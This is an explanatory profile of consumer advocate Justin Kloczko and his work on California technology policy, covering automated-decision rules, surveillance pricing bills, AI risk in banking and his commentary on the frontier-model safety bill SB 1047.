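# Justin Kloczko on California AI Bills, OpenAI's Restructuring and AI Company Accountability

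## Who is Justin Kloczko, and what is his role in California AI policy?

Justin Kloczko is the tech and privacy advocate at Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit consumer group in Los Angeles. He writes reports, opinion articles and ongoing commentary on California's technology bills. Since 2023, much of that work has been about artificial intelligence: automated decisions about loans and jobs, AI in banking, companies' use of personal data to set prices, and the state's attempts to regulate developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. He holds no public office, and any influence he has comes through letters to lawmakers and regulators, published work and the press.

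Kloczko treats the dangers of AI as a problem of corporate power. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take safety measures against catastrophic harm. Kloczko responded that if the governor wanted to curb risky AI, he was "going to have to tackle corporate power". He pointed out that TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon, had opposed SB 1047 and four other technology bills, and that the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed all but one of the five. Another of the five concerned children's data, and Kloczko sees it and SB 1047 as part of the same fight against largely the same opponents.

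### From court reporting to advocacy

Before working on AI policy, Kloczko covered local government, education and criminal justice in Connecticut for the Hartford Advocate, the Middletown Press and the Manchester Journal Inquirer, according to his Consumer Watchdog staff biography, *Justin Kloczko*. He later covered civil litigation at the Los Angeles Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, and wrote The Debaser, an independent newsletter on Los Angeles culture and politics.

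His best-known reporting at the Daily Journal concerned the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, the city's public utility, and the City Attorney's Office, which represents the city in court. The utility had botched its customer billing, and federal prosecutors later described the lawsuit that followed as collusive, meaning that lawyers on opposite sides had secretly worked together. According to the Justice Department, the utility's former head, David Wright, took a bribe and pushed for a $30 million no-bid contract for lawyer Paul Paradis's company. Wright was sentenced to six years in prison. The department also said that the utility's former information security chief pleaded guilty to making false statements to investigators.

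Thomas Peters, who had run the City Attorney's civil litigation branch, admitted aiding and abetting extortion. He had threatened to fire one of the city's outside lawyers unless the lawyer paid off someone threatening to reveal damaging information about the billing case. A judge gave him nine months of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former top city attorney gets 9 months of home detention* (2023).

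Consumer Watchdog credits Kloczko's stories with leading to the prosecutions. The stories did come first, but it is hard to establish how much they contributed, and prosecutors said Paradis's cooperation helped secure the other three guilty pleas. LA Press Club's *62nd SoCal Journalism Awards Winners* lists Kloczko in second place for local political and government reporting in 2020, for his coverage of the utility scandal.

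### Consumer Watchdog and its money

Harvey Rosenfield, a public interest lawyer, founded Consumer Watchdog in 1985 as the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights. Its *About Us* page carries the slogan "Expose. Confront. Change." The group works through investigative reports, press campaigns, lobbying at the state capitol, lawsuits and ballot measures.

The group became known for Proposition 103, a ballot measure that Rosenfield wrote and California voters narrowly passed in 1988. Opponents spent more than $80 million against it, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Harvey Rosenfield*. The measure made the state insurance commissioner an elected official and required insurers to get the commissioner's approval before raising rates. It also allowed members of the public to intervene in rate cases to argue against increases, and to collect fees for that work. Insurers pay those fees and pass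 the cost on to their customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He claims to have saved California homeowners billions* (2024).

In a 2018 filing with the state insurance department, Consumer Watchdog listed its main sources of money as public contributions, grants, attorneys' fee awards and this intervenor funding. The tax data in ProPublica's *Consumer Watchdog* show revenue of $3.43 million in 2023, including $2.5 million from contributions and just under $1 million from "program services", the line where earned fees would normally appear. The balance has varied considerably from year to year, and in 2019 program services brought in $3.6 million and contributions only $1.26 million. Grantable's *Consumer Watchdog*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists 14 grantmakers that gave the group $3.6 million between 2020 and 2024, led by the Sustainable Markets Foundation with $1.5 million.

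Consumer Watchdog's intervenor fees are contested. The group received $1,427,280.80 in 2025, according to state data reported by Insurance Journal (2026). That was 97 percent of the programme's awards that year and more than double the $643,530 the group received in 2024, according to Araullo in *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*. Jamie Court, the group's president, told Rahim (2026), in *A consumer group that blocks insurance hikes now faces state attack*, that the fees had totalled $3 million since 2020, or 13 percent of the group's budgets over the period. The figures are compatible, but almost half of the $3 million came in 2025, so the average understates how much the fees mattered that year.

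Critics say that Rosenfield wrote his own group's income into law. A spokesman for Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara accused the group of "defending its own insurance piggy bank". John Garamendi, a congressman who twice held Lara's office, defended it, saying, "Yes, they're a big pain, but that's their job." By the group's own analysis, its interventions contributed to $5.51 billion in savings over two decades, against $11.6 million in fees. The group calculated the savings by comparing what insurers requested with what they finally got. The insurance department objected that this ignores its own role in negotiating the requests down. The objection is fair, but as the Los Angeles Times observed, the group would have saved consumers more than it cost them even if it were responsible for only a tiny fraction of the reductions.

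In 2025, Lara proposed changes to the fee programme that would require intervenors to prove a "substantial contribution" to the final decision before collecting anything. Rahim reported in July 2026 that the rules were awaiting a final legal review and that the group was considering a lawsuit.

Consumer Watchdog's fees come from insurance rate cases, so they don't give it an obvious financial stake in how California regulates frontier models. Its financial interest is more direct when Kloczko writes about the algorithms insurers use to set premiums, because rate cases are one place where disputes over those algorithms would be heard.

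### How a California bill becomes law

A bill can start in either the Senate (numbered SB) or the Assembly (numbered AB). Committees that specialise in its subject first take testimony and letters from supporters and opponents, and they can amend the bill or stop it. If it gets through, the full house votes on it. A bill that passes then goes through the same process in the other house, and the first house must agree to any changes the second makes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it hardly ever does.

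SB 1047 cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in early April 2024 over the objections of the state chamber of commerce, which called its requirements "confusing and infeasible" and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government (CalChamber, 2024). Both houses passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it. In language close to Kloczko's, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, described the veto as a setback for "oversight of massive corporations" (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

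A bill's text can change very late in the legislative process. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis, for a hearing on 11 September 2025, covers a version amended six days earlier. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Someone who supports or opposes a California bill may therefore be taking a position on a different version from the one that reaches the governor.

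On 31 August 2026 the Assembly let a bill against surveillance pricing lapse, so it died without a veto. Surveillance pricing means charging people different prices for the same thing based on their personal data. Kloczko (2026), in *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies*, blamed "small business fear mongering" for the bill's failure.

Kloczko's work on SB 1047 in 2024 followed the legislative calendar. While the bill was before the legislature, a post on Consumer Watchdog's site explained its terms and linked to the group's letter of support. Another post on the site pointed out that the bill largely let companies report on their own safety practices and covered only models that cost $100 million or more to train. Once the bill reached Governor Newsom, Kloczko focused on Newsom and his warning that the state could "over-regulate". The article on corporate power came after Newsom vetoed the bill.

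### The privacy agency and the attorney general

Much of California's policy on automated decisions comes from a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), rather than the legislature. The agency, which now also calls itself CalPrivacy, writes and enforces the detailed rules under the state's voter-approved privacy law. It publishes a draft and takes public comments, and then its board votes on the result. Its first set of rules took nearly a year and drew more than 1,000 pages of comments.

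The rules that apply most directly to AI cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a home. The agency released a draft in November 2023. The following March, Kloczko (2024) asked in *Are Draft AI Regs Too Strong or Too Weak?* whether the draft had a loophole. The board approved a final version in July 2025. Kloczko (2025) criticized it in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, writing that the rules would "formalize a future where humans are no longer in the loop".

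The agency settled with Honda in March 2025 over the carmaker's handling of personal data. It has also run an enforcement sweep of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Kloczko covered the sweep in the months before he published *Consumer Alert Shows Need to Pass New Bill on Surveillance Pricing* (2025).

Courts and Congress can both limit the agency. In June 2023 a judge postponed enforcement of its new regulations until March 2024, after the state chamber of commerce sued for a delay. Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is the larger threat. Kloczko (2024) warned in *Privacy Agency Talks Specter of Federal Preemption* that a privacy bill then before Congress would "virtually defang" the agency.

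The attorney general, whom Californians elect separately from the governor, enforces state law in the courts. Only the attorney general could have brought enforcement actions under SB 1047. The office also supervises charities. A nonprofit must use its charitable assets for its stated purpose, and the attorney general may demand records, investigate, and sue to stop directors from diverting those assets or to recover assets already diverted. A charity must notify the office before transferring substantially all of its assets. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and opponents of its restructuring took their case to the attorney general because of these powers.

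### What he writes about

According to an author note on Kloczko's *Consumer Alert*, he has written 104 articles. Most of them are about data privacy, pricing, driverless cars, insurance and energy. His author archive gained 13 items between December 2025 and early September 2026. Five were about Uber, chiefly its plans for driverless taxis and its campaign to weaken its legal liability for accidents. Three were about home insurance after the Los Angeles fires, and two were about a climate case before the US Supreme Court. The other three covered surveillance pricing, data brokers and insurers' algorithms, and none of the 13 were about frontier models.

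Consumer Watchdog's *Our Issues* page has no heading for AI and lists it under privacy, next to surveillance and control of personal information. Reporters seem to consult the group mostly about prices. Of 30 press items from August 2024 to January 2026 on its *Privacy Video* page, which includes Kloczko's interviews, 17 concern personalised pricing. One is about the eye-scanning orbs from another venture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

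The earliest item on AI in his archive dates from 29 March 2023, when Consumer Watchdog released a report on the flaws of algorithmic profiling and sent the CPPA a letter about it. An opinion article for the news site CalMatters that May was about people whom software turns down for home loans and jobs. A report on Wall Street banks' use of AI followed in January 2024. On 22 June 2026, he warned that the predictive models home insurers apply to wildfire risk were about to reach car insurance. If pricing algorithms count as AI, his 2 September 2026 article on the failed pricing bill is a later example.

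Kloczko's background as a court reporter shows in his work. He looks for who paid whom and who used to work where. In 2023 he reported that a state utilities commissioner who had been a lawyer for the driverless-car company Cruise had voted in the company's favour, and that the CPPA's new head of enforcement had recently been a top lawyer at Amazon. In 2024 he noted that Microsoft, which endorsed the federal privacy bill, was the top campaign contributor to the bill's author, Senator Maria Cantwell. This kind of reporting is good for showing who stands to gain from a rule, but less useful for judging whether a particular safety test would work.

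Frontier developers first appear in the archive on 27 July 2023, in a post about voluntary promises of "safety, security and transparency" by OpenAI, Meta, Google and others. These developers became a main subject only in 2024, with the posts on SB 1047.

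## What harms from AI do his reports describe, and what remedies do they propose?

Most of the AI in Kloczko's reports is ordinary commercial software that scores loan applicants, sorts CVs, trades shares or sets prices. The harm he describes is usually a company using people's personal data against them without their knowledge. At first he wanted companies to tell people about the software and let them opt out. By 2025 he was campaigning to ban one use, surveillance pricing.

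### Loans, jobs and homes

Consumer Watchdog's *Unseen Hand* (2023) appeared while the CPPA was preparing to write its rules on automated decisions. It has no byline, but it is in Kloczko's archive, and he made much the same case under his own name in CalMatters that May. The group gathered examples from journalists, lawsuits and regulators, and did not test any software itself.

The mortgage evidence is the strongest. The Markup, a news site, reported in 2021 that lenders turned down applicants of colour more often than white applicants with similar finances. *Unseen Hand* turns this into a claim that lenders gave 40 to 80 percent more loans to white people, but The Markup's percentages were for rejections. If a lender rejects 5 percent of its white applicants and 9 percent of its Black applicants, its rejection rate is 80 percent higher for Black applicants, but white applicants are only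 about 4 percent more likely to get a loan. The discrimination is real, but it is much smaller than the wording in *Unseen Hand* suggests.

On housing, the group described a disabled man in Connecticut who could not move in with his mother because a tenant-screening company's software had flagged a shoplifting arrest that never led to a conviction. Software that matches people by name makes more mistakes with common names, and more than 12 million Latinos in the U.S. share just 26 surnames. On hiring, the main example is Facebook's 2019 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union over software that showed ads for jobs such as truck driving to men but not women.

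Some of the broader claims are weak. Kloczko (2023) repeated a forecast, which he credited to the ACLU, that 85 percent of algorithms will give false results this decade because of bias, but he did not explain how anyone would count the algorithms or the errors. Consumer Watchdog also blamed university enrolment software for students dropping out in debt. It cited a survey of 1,000 dropouts, in which those with loans owed $14,000 on average, but those figures do not connect the debt to the software.

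Consumer Watchdog based its remedy on European law, asking the CPPA for a right to refuse any decision "based on fully or partially automated processing" that had legal or other significant effects, such as denying someone a loan or a job. Companies would also have to explain the main factors behind a decision in plain terms. The group cited a Swedish bank that had told customers what types of data it used to judge credit applications but not what would lead to a refusal. The Swedish regulator found that this broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The proposal was broader than the GDPR because it included partially automated decisions, while the GDPR's right covers only decisions made solely by automated means.

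An opt-out helps only the people who know about it and use it, so a biased program can still be used on everyone else. California's privacy law also applies only to businesses, so the rules could not have covered two examples in *Unseen Hand*: tax-audit software that selected Black taxpayers at least three times as often as others, and a sentencing tool that recommended longer terms for Black defendants.

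### The Clearview AI complaint

The right to opt out was also central to Consumer Watchdog's complaint against Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police. Staff attorney Ryan Mellino, not Kloczko, wrote the complaint. The group sent it to Attorney General Rob Bonta and the CPPA on 28 November 2023, according to Ng's *Call to Investigate Clearview AI*.

Clearview copies photographs from social media and the public web, and by 2023 it had about 40 billion. In Consumer Watchdog's *Clearview AI Cover Letter and Report* (2023), Mellino argued that the company was breaking the law on children's data and that regulators should shut down its collection. He also argued that people could not really opt out, because the software would collect their pictures again.

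Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's chief executive, rejected this in Biometric Update's *California watchdog has strong words for Clearview, but CEO says they’re mistaken*. He said the company blocked further collection of images of Californians who had opted out, that it held no information about anyone's age, and that a federal agency had found its software highly accurate across all demographic groups. Mellino had cited the end of a state moratorium on police facial recognition as a reason to act urgently, but Biometric Update pointed out that the moratorium had covered only body cameras.

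Mellino's reply, published by Consumer Watchdog, was strongest on the opt-out. Clearview told people on its form that it could find them only by image and that it would delete the photo they submitted. Mellino asked how the company could then recognise new pictures of them. It could in principle keep a scan of the face, but that is the kind of data the person wanted deleted. Only an inspection could settle what Clearview does, and the group had asked for an investigation. On age, Mellino answered that anyone can recognise an eight-year-old in a photograph. He also wrote several paragraphs about Ton-That's past links to far-right activists, which have no bearing on whether the company complies with privacy law.

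### Could Wall Street's AI cause a financial crisis?

In January 2024 the group turned to a possible harm to the whole economy. Kloczko wrote in CalMatters' *Wall Street is betting big on AI. California consumers must be protected* (2024) that he had spent several months searching the patent office's records on investment banks. Consumer Watchdog's *Hallucinating Risk* (2024) presents the results and warns that AI could cause the next recession.

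The mechanism is herding, in which many firms make the same move because they rely on the same data or the same model. Suppose several large banks train their software on the same market history. The programs then value mortgages or shares in similar ways, which causes no trouble in normal times. But when something happens that was not in the data, such as a nationwide fall in house prices, their valuations are wrong in the same direction, and the banks all try to sell at once. Prices fall further, and the losses spread to the banks' lenders and trading partners. Regulators find the fault late because nobody can easily see how the models produce their results.

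This argument is serious, and its best support comes from Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In a 2020 paper with Lily Bailey, he compared the danger to the 2008 crisis, when the financial sector relied on three credit rating agencies whose similar models all proved faulty. In October 2023 he called an AI-driven crisis "nearly unavoidable" within a decade. Gerard Hoberg, a finance professor at the University of Southern California, was more guarded, telling the group that there would be "some systemic risk" if companies began using automation in bigger markets.

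The group's historical cases are mixed. Herding probably contributed to the hedge fund losses of 2007 and the crash that followed, but both happened without modern AI. In the 2012 Knight Capital case, one trading firm's faulty software bought $7 billion of shares in under an hour, which was not herding because only one company was involved.

The patent and spending data support much less than the headline claim:

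- The US patent office published nearly 80,000 AI-related applications in 2020, but that figure covers every industry.
- Five banks filed more than 90 percent of the banking sector's AI patents. The executive summary puts Capital One first, while a later page puts Bank of America first, with 1,396 filings between 2010 and 2021.
- JPMorgan Chase spent $12 billion in 2022, but on technology of all kinds.

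These figures show that a few rich banks dominate AI in finance. Herding would also require those banks to share data or models, and the group has no evidence that they do. If anything, a bank applies for a patent to stop rivals from copying its software. An application also doesn't show that the bank ever used the invention.

The group's claims about false information were better supported. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Flags New AI Risks From Hallucinations, Criminal Use* (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and JPMorgan have since warned their investors about flawed or hallucinating AI. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance Landscape Analysis* (2026) concluded that regulators still lag behind the industry.

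*Hallucinating Risk* recommends warning labels on AI that gives financial advice, similar to those in the European Union's AI Act. It also borrows two proposals from Public Citizen, another consumer group, which wanted AI advisers held to the same standard as human ones and outside auditors to check investment models for herding. Only the audits address the crisis in the title, since letting customers opt out of automated loan decisions would not stop five banks from selling at the same moment.

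Kloczko has written little about chatbots apart from this work on banks. *Hallucinating Risk* compares ChatGPT to "an overly eager intern" who answers quickly even when wrong.

### What happened to the privacy agency's rules

The remedies in both *Unseen Hand* and *Hallucinating Risk* depended on the California Privacy Protection Agency writing strong rules on automated decision-making technology. The agency's November 2023 draft included most of what Consumer Watchdog wanted. Businesses would have had to notify people before using the technology, explain its logic and let them opt out, even where it only helped a person decide. The draft covered lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, healthcare, and essential goods and services. People could also have kept their personal data out of AI training. Kloczko called the draft "a strong start", according to Consumer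 Watchdog's *Latest Privacy Releases*. In December the agency's board sent the draft back instead of releasing it for public comment.

In CalMatters' *California's battle over data privacy and algorithm protections reaches a crossroads* (2025), Kloczko wrote that by April 2025 the board had proposed deleting specific protections in criminal justice, education, employment and essential goods such as food. It had also committed to dropping the rules on AI training data and targeted advertising, and some members wanted to remove the language on automated decisions entirely. He gave the example of a restaurant worker who depends on tips. Scheduling software could keep her off the lucrative weekend shifts because of when she takes breaks or where she lives, and under the April proposal she would have no right to know why. Three months later, the board approved a final version that he called watered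 down.

Kloczko blamed pressure from business and Newsom. He also pointed to changes at the agency, including the departure of its first director, Ashkan Soltani, and the removal of Vinhcent Le, a board member who favoured stronger privacy rules. The timing is consistent with his explanation but doesn't prove it.

Businesses had two main arguments, and the source for both is Kloczko, who opposed them. The US Chamber of Commerce made the legal one, telling the agency that it had no authority to create opt-out rules for automated decisions. Kloczko's position is stronger, because the law that voters passed in 2020 requires the agency to issue regulations "governing access and opt-out rights" for automated decision technology. But that requirement does not list which decisions the rules must cover, so the board had some room to narrow them.

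The other argument was about the cost of the rules. Kloczko replied that the industry had made the same threat for decades while tech companies grew and stayed in California. That is a fair reason to distrust the largest companies' predictions, but the board can't use it to judge what the rules would cost a restaurant chain or a small lender, and he gave no estimate.

### Surveillance pricing

Kloczko's most sustained campaign has been about prices. In *Surveillance Price Gouging*, Kloczko (2024) gave the example of a television at Target. The shop's app priced it at $499.99, but when the shopper drove into Target's car park, the app detected the phone's location and raised the price to $599.99. The television and the shop's costs were the same, but a shopper who has already made the trip is less likely to go elsewhere, so Target could charge 20 percent more.

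He distinguishes this from dynamic pricing, in which a price moves with supply and demand for everyone, but his own list of cases doesn't clearly separate the two. It includes Amazon's 2.5 million price changes a day, which could be entirely dynamic. He also wrote that the travel site Orbitz charged Mac users more for hotels. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2564* (2026) describes Orbitz as steering Mac users towards pricier hotels, which is manipulative but doesn't involve charging them a different price for the same room.

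His ride-hailing tests are also weak evidence of personalised pricing, because a few pairs of fares cannot separate the effect of personal data from second-by-second changes in demand. When Consumer Watchdog ordered pairs of identical trips at the same time, one rider paid $5 more on Lyft and one paid $1 more on Uber. In 2025 he found a gap of just over a dollar between two Uber fares to a Chicago airport, which he reported in *Consumer Alert Details Uber Example of Surveillance Pricing*. Uber said that it considered only geography and demand, but it had begun posting the notice that New York requires from companies that set prices with personal data. Kloczko reasonably asked what data that was. Consumer Reports, which found fake discounts on both apps, did not dispute the companies' statement that they don't personalise base fares.

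The evidence for hidden price differences in general is stronger. Consumer Reports and two partner groups had more than 400 shoppers check live prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Nearly three-quarters of the items had different prices for different people, and a dozen eggs at one Washington supermarket cost from $3.99 to $4.79. But these were price experiments, and the published findings do not establish that Instacart used personal data to decide who paid more. The Federal Trade Commission has found at least 250 businesses with technology capable of surveillance pricing, but this does not show that they use it to raise prices. Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, says there is "no conclusive evidence" of companies doing so.

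Even when companies personalise prices, customers don't always end up worse off. The Assembly committee's staff cited research in which rivals with equal access to data compete so hard for each customer that prices fall. If one company has much better data than the others, it can keep its customers and charge more. That fits Kloczko's concern about large retailers better than his broader claim that individual prices are always bad.

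California already bans some of this in insurance. Consumer Watchdog argued in a rate case that the insurer Farmers had overcharged long-standing customers by 4 to 13 percent a year because it judged them unlikely to shop around, which Proposition 103 forbids. Kloczko's 2024 report also criticised driving scores used in other states, which penalise people who drive late at night, many of them low-paid shift workers. He continued this argument in June 2026, when he warned about wildfire-style models in car insurance.

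For other industries, he proposed in 2024 that sellers disclose their use of personal data and offer a "standard price", meaning what they would have charged without that data. Under this proposal, Target would have had to tell the shopper in the car park about the location tracking and offer a price that didn't depend on it.

### From AB 446 to AB 2564

The legislation went further than Kloczko had. Consumer Watchdog and a grocery workers' union sponsored AB 446, by Assemblymember Chris Ward, which began as what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "blanket ban". The Assembly passed it 47 to 20 in May 2025. In late August the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to grocery stores and price increases, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 446* (2025).

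Ward withdrew the bill rather than accept this. Business groups had argued the bill would disrupt loyalty programmes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sponsor Pulls California Data-Based Pricing Bill* (2025). In Consumer Watchdog's *Industry Disinformation Kills Surveillance Pricing Bill*, Kloczko said Senate leaders appeared to have "fallen for" a misunderstanding, since the bill already exempted those programmes.

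Ward tried again in 2026 with AB 2564, this time sponsored by Consumer Reports and TechEquity. The new bill applied only to goods, so it did not cover ride-hailing fares, hotel rooms or tutoring, which supply many of Kloczko's examples. Kloczko still cited the Uber and Lyft test in support of the bill.

Retailers objected mainly that AB 2564 restricted discounts as well as price increases. CalChamber's *Setting the Record Straight on AB 2564* (2026) added that small shops might drop offers because they lacked the staff to keep the required disclosures up to date. Ward amended the bill on 21 August to allow more discounts, including offers to first-time visitors and to people who had left something in an online basket. According to CalMatters' *AB 2564* (2026), the retailer had to base each of these discounts on that one fact alone, offer it equally to everyone who qualified, and not combine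 the fact with other personal data. The Orange County Business Council (2026) replied that real marketing systems use several pieces of information at once.

The Senate passed the bill 22 to 14 on 31 August, the last day of the session, but the Assembly never held the final vote on the Senate's changes. Writing for Consumer Watchdog two days later, Kloczko argued that small businesses rarely have the data or software for surveillance pricing and could still offer 20 percent off everything. He was right about ordinary sales and most loyalty schemes, but he listed the exemptions without their conditions, and the bill would have banned some tailored offers. A grocer could have sent a nappy coupon to everyone who had recently bought nappies, but not to people its software had flagged as likely new parents.

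Limiting the ban to price increases, as CalChamber wanted, would have allowed those offers but left an easy way around the law. Target could list the television at $599.99 for everyone and send a $100 discount to anyone outside the car park, and shoppers would pay what they had paid before. Senator Catherine Blakespear warned in the final debate of prices that companies inflate and then "artificially" discount, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*.

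Other states have settled for less:

| Measure | Applies to | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 446, original scope | Goods and services | Bans prices based on personal data | Narrowed in August 2025 |
| AB 446, as narrowed | Grocery stores | Bans increases only | Withdrawn in September 2025 |
| AB 2564 | Retail goods | Bans increases and most tailored discounts | Died on 31 August 2026 |
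| Maryland | Grocery stores | Bans surveillance pricing but exempts discounts | Passed in April 2026 |
| New York | Retailers that personalise prices | Requires a notice to customers | In force by December 2025 |

Colorado's governor vetoed a bill over the same worry about discounts. Maryland's ban, the first in the country, looks much like the version of AB 446 that Ward had refused seven months earlier. Activists complained that loopholes made the ban ineffective. The California Retailers Association says it would support a law against using personal data to charge people unfairly high prices, so the narrower version may well be on offer again when the legislature returns on 7 December.

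## Why did he support SB 1047, and what did he say about later AI laws?

Kloczko supported SB 1047 because he thought lawmakers had failed to regulate social media in time and were about to repeat the mistake with AI. AI companies had already promised to test their models and manage the risks, and he wanted a law that would hold them to those promises. He wrote four posts about the bill between July and September 2024. They describe its purpose fairly, but they understate its requirements and misreport the position of Anthropic, one of the companies it would have regulated. He is not known to have commented on SB 53, the narrower law that California passed a year later.

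### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered new versions of those models if a company spent more than $10 million on retraining them and used enough computing power.

The bill was about extreme harms. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a "critical harm" as one of these, or something comparably grave:

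- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime for a person

Under SB 1047, before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and record enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. If the risk was unreasonable, it could not release the model. Independent auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify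 customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum was $10 million. The limit for later violations was 30 percent. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order.

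### Social media and the voluntary promises

In Consumer Watchdog's *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature*, Kloczko asked readers to imagine that companies like Facebook had been required 20 years ago to show that their products were safe. He wrote that because no law required this, social media disrupted elections and damaged people's mental health "on a massive scale".

The comparison is a good argument for regulating an industry before it becomes too powerful to control, but a weaker one for SB 1047, which would not have covered either of the harms he named. A chatbot that made thousands of teenagers depressed would not have met the bill's definition of critical harm.

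His argument about voluntary promises went back to July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to safety commitments with the Biden White House (Associated Press, 2023). Kloczko responded within a week in Consumer Watchdog's *The White House AI Guidelines*. The companies had agreed to internal and external testing, but the agreement did not specify who would do the external tests or what they had to include. The promise to label AI-generated content left out chatbots. He wrote that the pledge alone amounted to telling powerful companies, "Yea, we trust you," and he wanted an executive order that would make companies follow the federal government's existing guidance on AI risk.

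A year later he argued that SB 1047 largely required developers to do what they had already agreed to do, "except they don't actually want to be held to it", and that the bill was "calling their bluff".

This is his best argument, and Anthropic (2024) backed up much of it. In a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July 2024, it wrote that the bill's safety protocols were similar in spirit to policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted voluntarily. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish such policies. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, the companies had also said their White House commitments would last until regulation covered much the same issues. Yet the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) cited those commitments as a reason to vote against SB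 1047 and wait for a national approach.

Still, the bill went well beyond the promises, which came with no penalties, no audits under state rules and no legal ban on releasing a dangerous model. Kloczko himself complained in 2023 that the promises were too vague to mean much, so it is hard to argue that a detailed bill mostly repeated them.

He also reassured readers, correctly, that the bill covered only the biggest models and would not affect most companies. He was less careful in describing these models, calling them systems "that haven't been invented yet" but also saying they had the computing power of ChatGPT, which was already on the market.

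### From the amendments to the veto

In its July letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers made a long list of changes. Lawmakers made many of them in August. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that it would not happen. Lawmakers also dropped a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models. In Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, Kloczko wrote that the bill had been somewhat weakened but that its framework was intact.

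He got one important change wrong. He told readers that the attorney general could now seek a court order only after a catastrophe. The final text limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger but put no such limit on court orders, so the amended bill was stronger than Kloczko said. Anthropic (2024) complained about the missing limit in a letter to Newsom on 21 August, noting that the attorney general could still act "before any harm has occurred". Kloczko also said the bill was moving to the Senate floor, when it had just come out of committee in the Assembly. The Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate gave final approval the next day.

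Kloczko's claim that developers "will not be going to jail" was not quite right when he first made it in July. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced by LegiPlex, expanded the crime of perjury, and Anthropic was still asking lawmakers to remove that language on 23 July. In theory, prosecutors could have charged an executive who knowingly lied in a safety filing, but no one would have gone to prison for an honest mistake. The August amendments removed the perjury provision, leaving only civil penalties in the bill that reached Newsom.

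After the veto, Kloczko wrote in Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* that SB 1047 would have worked by "simply making companies test for safety". He knew the bill did more than that, because his July post mentioned the shutdown requirement and the protections for whistleblowers. His later description leaves out liability, shutdowns and customer checks, which worried opponents far more than testing did.

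His most serious error concerns Anthropic. In early September he listed it among the companies that "still don't like the bill", and on 30 September he wrote that it had opposed the bill and lobbied Newsom's office to kill it. But Anthropic had told Newsom in an August letter that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". It said it was "not certain of this" and set out its remaining concerns, but it did not ask for a veto. ThePrint carried a news report quoting the letter. Kloczko could have used the letter to show that a company the law would have covered thought the burden was probably manageable, but this didn't fit his picture of an industry united against regulation.

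### The case against the bill

The best argument against SB 1047, made in Anthropic's July letter, was that nobody yet knew which safety practices would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic had spent months writing its own policy and still found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. If the state wrote detailed standards too early, it could lock the industry into practices that did not work. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own plans and share liability if a bad plan contributed to a disaster. The August amendments moved the bill a long way toward that approach, so the objection is much weaker against the final version.

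Another objection was that the bill regulated the wrong people. NetChoice (2024), a tech trade group, and its co-signatories told Newsom that it targeted the development of models "instead of misuse". By that reasoning, an AI developer is like a laptop maker, whom we don't blame when a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop. Anthropic's answer was that a laptop maker can't prevent this, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse. That is convincing for models the developer keeps on its own computers, but less so for models anyone can download, because users can strip out the safeguards and the bill left the original developer with duties for copies that others had cheaply modified.

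The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) went further in its request for a veto, saying that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". This describes the bill poorly, since it asked for reasonable care. Other critics thought the bill had become too weak. An article in Tech Policy Press warned that lawmakers might pass it and then believe they had dealt with AI.

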